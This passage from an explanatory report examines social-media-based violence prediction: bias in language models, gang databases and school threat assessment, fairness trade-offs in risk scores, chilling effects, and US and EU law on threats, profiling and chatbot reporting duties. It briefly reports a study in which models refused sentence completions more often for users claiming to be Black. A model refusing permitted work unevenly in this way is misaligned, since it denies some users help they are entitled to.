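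Models do not always err by being too suspicious. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open-weight models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English. Completing a sentence is a very different task from rating a threat, so this doesn't contradict Törnberg, but it suggests that developers have to measure bias in the task the software will perform.

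### Readers from the neighbourhood

People misread posts too, especially posts from communities they don't know. The social work researcher Desmond Patton and his colleagues study posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. For *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), two young Chicagoans interpreted a young woman's tweets before social workers decided which were aggressive.

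*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) examines why local experts and social work students classified the same tweets and pictures differently. The students saw a raised middle finger as disrespectful, while the local experts considered it neutral. The experts could also find a picture more alarming, because they recognized hand signs that insulted a particular gang. The most common reason for disagreement was that the experts knew somebody in the picture and knew, for example, that he was in prison or had been killed.

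Some aggressive posts follow grief. Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018), in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, found more aggressive tweets in the two days after a tweet about loss. According to *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, the increase was 13% on the first day and 21% on the second. The same paper notes that no research had established how closely aggressive posts were linked to violence offline. An outreach worker who knew about the death might visit the family, but an analyst who saw only the later tweet might report a threat.

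Software can use some of this context. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) reports that a user's recent posts and a vocabulary built from local language both helped classify aggression and loss. But language and local references vary between gangs, so a tool built in one part of Chicago may fail in another.

In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) advise outreach programmes not to use general-purpose language models to detect violence yet. They asked six models to respond to ten everyday conflicts as if they were people of various races and ages from different American counties. Given a list of options, the models always chose the most passive. The probabilities they assigned to violent responses varied with the persona, and were lower for 15-year-olds than for adults, contrary to research on real people. Because the experiment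 tested how models imagine people behaving rather than how well they detect violence, it doesn't show how often they would wrongly flag a real post.

### Labels that record policing

Risk scores are based on recorded outcomes, and police record violence more completely in some places than in others. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an assault. If police identify half of the attackers in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, they record 100 violent people per 1,000 in the first and 50 in the second. A score that matched those records perfectly would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous on average, although the two neighbourhoods are equally violent.

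Gang databases measure violence even less directly, because they record who officers believe is in a gang. The London police's Gangs Matrix gave each person on it a harm score, and officers used social media, including music videos, to link people to gangs. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% of the people on the Matrix were Black, compared with 27% of those the police held responsible for serious youth violence. Roughly two in five people on the Matrix had a harm score of zero. A model trained to predict who was on it would mostly have predicted whom officers suspected.

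Entries can also be wrong. In 2016 California's state auditor found 42 people in the state's gang database whose records showed they were less than a year old when police added them. Officers had listed 28 of them for admitting to being gang members.

In 2014, The Verge described how an inference from social media harmed Jelani Henry, a Harlem teenager whom New York police had arrested over a shooting. His older brother belonged to a local crew, and prosecutors cited Henry's Facebook activity, including posts he had "liked", as evidence that he belonged to it too. The court refused bail, and he spent about 19 months in jail on Rikers Island before the case was dismissed.

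A "like" on a crew's post is weak evidence of membership in a neighbourhood where everyone knows the crew. If 80% of members liked such posts, and so did half of the other teenagers on the same streets, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.6. An officer who watched only the members' accounts would not find out how many harmless teenagers liked the posts too.

Closer monitoring distorts the records even when every entry is correct. If one school scans its pupils' accounts and another relies on teachers, the first will record more alarming posts even if pupils at both schools are equally angry. The school may then use those records to justify more scanning. Chicago's Strategic Subject List had a similar effect when officers searched it for suspects after a shooting.

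### Race and disability in schools

Schools refer some groups for threat assessment far more often than others. Searchlight New Mexico, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2019 that pupils in special education made up 18% of enrolment in Albuquerque's public schools but 56% of threat assessments. Black pupils made up 2.6% of enrolment and 9.6% of assessments. Pupils in special education were therefore almost six times as likely to be assessed as those outside it, and Black pupils about four times as likely as other pupils.

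Those figures do not show how many of the referrals were mistaken. Some disabilities make outbursts more common, and a pupil who shouts "I'll kill you" when overwhelmed has made a threat that somebody should look into. But if staff already know that he says this whenever the fire alarm goes off, changing how they prepare him for fire drills would do more good than assessing him again.

The results are more encouraging once a case reaches a team. In a 2018 study of 1,865 threats in 785 Virginia schools, Cornell and his colleagues found no significant association between a pupil's race and whether a team judged the threat serious. Having a weapon raised the odds of a serious rating more than fourfold. Being in special education raised them by about 27%, though the margin of error extended down to almost no difference. A companion study of 1,836 pupils found no significant differences between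 Black, Hispanic and white pupils in suspensions, school transfers or legal action. That is unusual in American schools, where Black pupils are generally punished more harshly. In the Florida records, too, the team's judgement predicted whether an attack followed much better than anything about the pupil's background did.

These results favour structured assessment, but they cover only pupils who had already been referred. Suppose teams suspend 26% of the pupils they assess, as in Florida, regardless of race. If Black pupils are four times as likely to be assessed, as in Albuquerque, they are also four times as likely to be suspended as a result of threat assessment. A study that compared only assessed pupils would find no racial difference in suspension rates.

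The Virginia studies also have no independent check on whether the teams' judgements were right. If teachers reported Black pupils for milder remarks and teams then took those remarks more seriously, the two errors could cancel out in the comparison. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same written cases, with only the pupil's race or disability changed.

### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

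Better data would reduce many of these errors, but an imperfect score would still treat groups unequally in some respect if their recorded rates of violence differed. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why, using an equation that follows from the counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

Among N people, of whom a share b become violent according to the records, a score with sensitivity s produces N × b × s correct flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones, where f is the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity). If p is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − p)/p false flags for every correct one, so:

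N × (1 − b) × f = N × b × s × (1 − p)/p

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − b) gives Chouldechova's relation:

f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − p) / p] × s

If two groups have the same p and s but different values of b, then f must differ between them. The only exceptions are a score that is never wrong when it flags someone, which makes f zero in both groups, and a score that never flags a violent person.

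The neighbourhoods with 100 and 50 recorded attackers per 1,000 people illustrate the choice. A developer can equalize any two of the three measures:

| Made equal | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false-alarm rate | 80 correct flags, 90 false | 40 correct flags, 95 false | 47% of flags are right in the first, 30% in the second |
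| Sensitivity and positive predictive value | 80 correct, 90 false | 40 correct, 45 false | 10% of harmless people are flagged in the first, 5% in the second |
| Positive predictive value and false-alarm rate | 38 correct, 43 false | 40 correct, 45 false | The score finds 38% of recorded attackers in the first, 80% in the second |

In the middle row, a harmless person in the first neighbourhood is twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, even though the score appears fair because a flag is equally reliable in both. The score flags 170 people in the first neighbourhood and 85 in the second, although the true number of attackers is the same. The test of reliability cannot reveal these disparities because it uses police records.

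Chouldechova was explaining a dispute about COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had correctly found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offence within two years.

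Equalizing the false-alarm rates without changing the reliability of a high-risk rating would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let reliability differ a little, since even a small difference leaves much more room to balance the errors. The choice depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, the false-alarm rate matters most to the harmless people who would lose their freedom. If it leads to a support programme, as in Chicago's READI, a group has more reason to object to low sensitivity, because more of its members miss out on help.

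### Whether triage avoids the problem

Chouldechova's relation applies to triage, as it does to any method of dividing people into two groups, including a teacher's hunch. Triage errors can be less harmful if a flag leads only to a conversation, which may also correct the mistake. For example, a counsellor can quickly learn what the software got wrong by asking a pupil what a phrase means.

A triage team can assess only a limited number of people, so bias against one group also affects everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people are reported, split evenly between two equally dangerous groups, and the team can assess 100 of them. If software misreads one group's dialect and raises its scores by 0.3 standard deviations, about 63 of the 100 people assessed will come from that group. Dangerous people in the other group will wait longer to be assessed, and their possible victims will wait longer for protection.

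Ranking may make dialect bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models showed more bias when they judged tweets with the same meaning together than when they rated tweets one at a time. A developer who tested a triage tool only on single posts could therefore underestimate how unfairly it would order a queue.

Triage also leaves more to people's discretion. Staff decide which reports to enter, whether to believe an explanation, and whether to call a parent or the police. A fixed procedure can limit this discretion once an assessment starts, and the Virginia results suggest that it helps. But it doesn't prevent a teacher from reporting one boy's threat and dismissing another's as a joke.

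### What an audit should record

An audit that looks only at flagged people will miss the disparities that arise earlier. It needs a record of every report, including the ones that staff closed at once:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Who or what raised the concern, and which accounts the school or police were already watching | Whether closer watching produces more cases |
| The exact words, the language or dialect, and whether a fluent reader checked them | Whether misreading causes false alarms or missed warnings |
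| The software's score, the human decision and the reason for any difference | Whether staff correct the software's bias or add their own |
| Waiting time and every action taken, from a conversation to an arrest | Whether similar cases get similar treatment |
| What happened later, and how anyone found out | Whether an outcome reflects violence or police attention |
| Race, disability and first language, which the assessor does not need to see in this record | Whether any of these differ between groups |

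Auditors should compare not only people already in the system but also each group's share of the reports with its share of the school or town. They can also work with speakers of several dialects to rewrite harmless and threatening posts in each dialect, then run every version through the software both alone and in a queue.

Audits of moderation systems should count missed threats as well as false alarms. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, even the more capable systems did little better than guessing. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety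 company, point out that if an audit reports only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated. A system that cannot interpret a language at all may flag nothing in it, and so miss a real plan to attack a school.

The most serious violence is too rare for even a careful audit to compare groups. If a quarter of the 38 serious injuries in the Florida records involved pupils from one group, an auditor would have about ten cases. If teams had recognized eight of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A quarter of the 1,533 attacks of all kinds would be about 380, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about four percentage points. An audit of fairness therefore has to rely mainly on these more common and mostly minor attacks.

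## Privacy, free speech and the law

When a school follows up a reported post, it intrudes mainly on the person who wrote it, whereas software that scores a whole population has to read what everybody writes. At the rates used earlier, a team that looks only at reported people examines about 370 harmless people for each one who goes on to commit serious violence, while the software examines about 20,000 harmless people for each one who kills within a year.

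Triage can be as intrusive as individual risk scoring if it starts with a scan instead of a reported threat. Gaggle scans the school accounts of every pupil in a district to produce its alerts, although it does not estimate any pupil's probability of violence.

### Whether people hold back when someone may be watching

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or reading for fear of the consequences. Much of the evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency collected data about internet use. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. After allowing for the earlier trend, Penney found that views fell by about a third immediately after the revelations.

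Much of that drop had other causes. Wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months, and without that article the drop was 24%. Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% over the same period, which leaves about 10 percentage points that surveillance might explain. Penney also reports a lasting decline, but it appears only when the Hamas article is left out.

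Google searches changed less. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker, who studied them with Alex Marthews, says that American searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's blog post, calls the change small but definite, and calls reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration.

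Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other events. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks and randomly varied whether a person saw an account of online data collection each time. People felt less comfortable searching, giving opinions and disclosing information just after seeing one. But people who saw more of these accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer, so there is little sign that the effect builds up. The experiment did not measure whether people changed their behaviour.

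*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) studied 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. A reminder that the government might see their data made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among the rest. Telling people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference. Kazakhs have more to fear from their government than most pupils have from a school, but the result suggests that a promise of privacy may not undo the effect of being watched.

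There is less evidence about pupils. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, about six in ten pupils at schools with monitoring software said they did not share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring. A 1997 experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues is more rigorous, though it concerned doctors. They played 562 Californian high school pupils a recording of a medical appointment. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 67% said they would go back for care, compared with 53% of those who heard no promise. The share was 72% among pupils who heard an unconditional promise and 62% among those who heard the doctor explain the exceptions.

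These were stated intentions. Whether scanning pupils' accounts stops them from asking for help still needs to be tested directly. If it does, a school loses warnings of violence as well as pupils' trust, because a suicidal pupil who doesn't ask for help may also be planning an attack.

### When a post is a crime

The American rule on threats is also based on the idea of a chilling effect. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some of the messages implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. Colorado's courts convicted him after asking only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

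The First Amendment does not protect a "true threat", a serious expression conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that to punish such a threat, the state must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that the speaker knew of a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. The majority reasoned that without this requirement, people would avoid lawful speech because they feared misjudging the line, a mistake by a court, or legal bills. It accepted that the rule makes some dangerous threats harder to prosecute.

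Justice Sonia Sotomayor favored a stricter standard for most threat cases. In her separate opinion, published by FindLaw, she warned that a high school student could go to prison for sending violent lyrics, and that outsiders are more likely to misread members of religious and cultural minorities. The research on dialect and gang-related posts supports her warning about misreading.

A conviction for a threat is also poor evidence of danger, because a person can be guilty of making a threat without posing one. In the first version of the invented case, Theo planned only to tape name cards to lockers, but he admitted that he had made his post sound sinister for fun. If a court decided that the post conveyed a serious threat, that admission could help prove recklessness.

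Questioning someone requires much less evidence than convicting them. American police can read a public post, knock on the author's door and ask to talk without suspecting a crime, though the person may refuse. They need reasonable suspicion to detain somebody briefly, and probable cause to make an arrest or get a search warrant. A counsellor who asks Theo what he meant needs only a reason to be concerned. Matti Saari's shooting videos broke no law, but the Finnish police were right to interview him.

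### Reading posts and private messages

American police generally need no warrant to read public posts, because the people who wrote them made them public. This is less certain when software collects years of posts by millions of people. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. Critics of mass monitoring make the same argument about posts, although people choose to publish their posts, unlike their movements. In Europe, data protection law covers public posts too, so an agency needs a legal basis for collecting them.

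Police usually need a warrant for private messages, but companies can volunteer them in an emergency. The US Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, a provider to give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of "death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure "without delay". This urgency requirement may help explain why companies have used imminence as their test. A company could instead argue that users consented to referrals by accepting its terms of service.

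Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to tell the authorities promptly when it learns of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen, even if they are not imminent. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so the company does not have to search everyone's content for threats. Social networks clearly count as hosts, but it is less clear whether private chatbots do.

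### The European ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems used to estimate "the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" if the estimate is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of that person's "personality traits and characteristics". The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

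The word "solely" is the hardest part of the ban to interpret. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that a system that also uses other information escapes the ban only if that information is real, substantial and meaningful. A tool that predicted terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would be illegal. A tool that rated children as future offenders because a sibling or friend had a high score would probably be illegal too. Software that helps an official decide on a prisoner's early release can be legal, because the official also considers past offences and behaviour in prison. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

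The ban therefore does not cover much of the scoring described earlier. A European version of the Philadelphia model would probably be legal because it would use criminal records, as the original did. Chicago's model for predicting who will be shot is outside the ban's wording, since being shot is not an offence. Predictions about places are also exempt, unless software uses a person's address to score that person. Britain is outside the EU, so the ban does not apply to its homicide project.

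Private companies are mostly exempt as well. The Commission applies the ban to them when they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, but not when they profile customers to protect their own business and predict crime only incidentally. It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot company that tries to identify future attackers, because its aim is then to predict crime.

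Police systems that fall outside the ban still count as "high-risk", and the Act will require trained people to oversee them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties until December 2027.

### Decisions made by a machine

Older European rules apply whatever data a score uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. A separate directive restricts automated decisions by police in a similar way.

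An agency cannot avoid these rules just by having an official approve each score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. In 2022 the same court examined software that checks airline passengers for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. According to the Commission's guidelines, the judges required a person to review every match individually, using objective criteria, to find false positives. According to the ruling, human reviewers rejected at least five in six matches in 2018 and 2019.

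The United States has no general federal equivalent. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score in sentencing if it came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence.

### From therapists to technology companies

A duty to warn would change a company's position more than any of these rules would. The idea comes from the case of Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in Berkeley, California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the university that he meant to kill her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

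In 1976 California's supreme court ruled in a suit brought by a victim's parents. It held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. The steps might include warning the person or calling the police.

Later rulings set different limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Californian court found no duty to warn after a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's supreme court extended the duty to all foreseeable victims. State laws in America now range from requiring a warning to only permitting one. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed disclosure of confidential information when there is a clear, serious and imminent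 danger to an identifiable person or group. Theo's post names a floor rather than a person, so it might not meet the narrower tests.

The economist Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that homicides rose by 5% in states that imposed a mandatory duty to warn on therapists, possibly because therapists avoided dangerous patients or patients stopped confiding in them. But 5% of the roughly 14,000 murders in the United States in 2025 would be about 700 deaths, a large number for a rule that affects only people who see a therapist. The study is a reason to test such laws carefully, but it is weak evidence that they cause so many deaths.

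The argument for extending a therapist's duty to act to companies is strongest for private chatbots, because the company's reviewers may be the only people who have read the conversation. It also seems strange that a therapist worried about one patient must act, while a company whose trained staff have the same worry about a user can just close the account.

Opponents reply that the company's staff have never met the user, see only text, and may be reading fiction. They add that a company that could be sued over each attacker it missed, but not over false alarms, would report far too many people. Users who expected to be reported might also stop confiding, as patients might.

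The effect of a duty to respond to threats depends heavily on whether it covers only what a company knows or also what it should have known. For a therapist, "should have known" means ordinary competence with a patient in the room, but for a company with hundreds of millions of users, it could mean scanning every conversation for threats. American courts might then treat the company as an agent of the government, which would let defendants challenge the evidence as the product of an illegal search. If the duty covers only what reviewers know, however, a company could avoid it by reviewing less. The best compromise is probably a duty that begins when a trained reviewer concludes that a user poses a serious danger to an identifiable person or place, combined with published figures on how many conversations the company reviews.

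### What governments had proposed by late 2026

Canada's Bill C-34 was before Parliament when the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits multiplied. The bill dates from 10 June 2026, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. One such detail is whether a crisis protocol means showing the user a helpline or calling the police.

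British Columbia's attorney general went further in September, asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). Four days after that report, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026)), but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one.

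In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits and public appeals. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a coalition of state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging stronger safeguards against the use of chatbots to plan gun violence. The letters have no legal force. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published three days before the letters, calls for a duty of care to be written into law. Such a duty could cover only what a chatbot says to a user, without requiring companies to tell the police about the user. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts but does not require companies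 to report threats against other people.

### One reported post and one score for everybody

The table shows how the main rules apply to Theo's post and to an imagined police system that uses residents' posts to score each resident's risk of killing someone.

| Question | Theo's post | A score for every resident |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses privacy? | Theo, his family and a few friends | Everyone who posts, and the people they write about |
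| Can US police read public posts without a warrant? | Yes | Probably, but courts have not settled it on this scale |
| Can US police read private messages? | With a warrant, or if a company volunteers them in an emergency | No, because a warrant needs probable cause about particular people |
| Could a US court punish the author? | Only for a true threat made at least recklessly | Not for a high score, which is no crime |
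| Does the EU ban apply? | Probably not, if people assess the post and software only helps them | Probably, if the score relies on posts alone |
| Do EU rules on automated decisions allow action? | Yes, if a trained person makes the decision | Not on the score alone, unless a law authorises it with safeguards |

The AI Act's ban appears to cover a score built from posts, even if posts are considered behaviour and not personality, because the Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated processing of personal data to predict behaviour. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban would also normally apply to a tax authority that profiles every taxpayer to predict tax crimes, because there is no reasonable suspicion of anyone in particular. Adding criminal records would not change the basis of the score for most residents, because they have none. The Act's exemption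 for systems used exclusively for national security is a larger gap, since an intelligence agency could build the same score.

### Safeguards and the warnings they cost

The simplest safeguard is to read someone's posts only after another person has raised a concern about them. This protects nearly everyone's privacy, but it misses attackers whom nobody reports. In the Rockefeller Institute's data, observers did not report 84 of the 150 mass shooters who had revealed violent thoughts or plans. Scanning public posts would have found only some of them, since most known disclosures were made in conversation or by text message.

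Limits on how long an agency keeps a report prevent an old joke from staying on someone's record into adulthood, but they also make it harder to connect separate warnings. The FBI received its two warnings about the Parkland attacker more than three months apart. A rule that deleted closed reports after 90 days would have erased the first before the second arrived, while a one-year rule would have kept both. A school could reasonably delete transient cases after a year and keep serious ones longer. US federal rules for shared criminal intelligence databases require police to review or delete an entry within five years.

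Requiring a human decision takes time, and an urgent case may wait in a queue. For a team that handles reported posts, the delay is usually hours. The earlier method flagged 17 million Americans, and reviewing each person for ten minutes would occupy about 1,400 full-time staff for a year. An agency that could not afford them would be tempted to approve the scores without reviewing them. People also make mistakes, as FBI staff did before the Parkland shooting, so a second person should check a sample of the cases that the first closes.

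Telling people about a record lets them correct it when the account was not theirs or an assessor misunderstood a phrase. After auditors found babies in California's gang database, the state began requiring police to tell adults before adding them and to let them contest the entry. Police can withhold notice if it would compromise an active investigation. American parents can already inspect their child's school records and ask for corrections.

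Telling someone that they have been reported may prompt them to hide any plan they have or act on it sooner. It may also reveal who made the report, and friends who expect to be identified will say less. A team can reduce both risks by waiting until it has dealt with any immediate danger and by leaving out the reporter's name. If the person disputes the record and the facts remain unclear, the team can keep the report and add the person's explanation to the file, so that whoever receives the next warning can read both.
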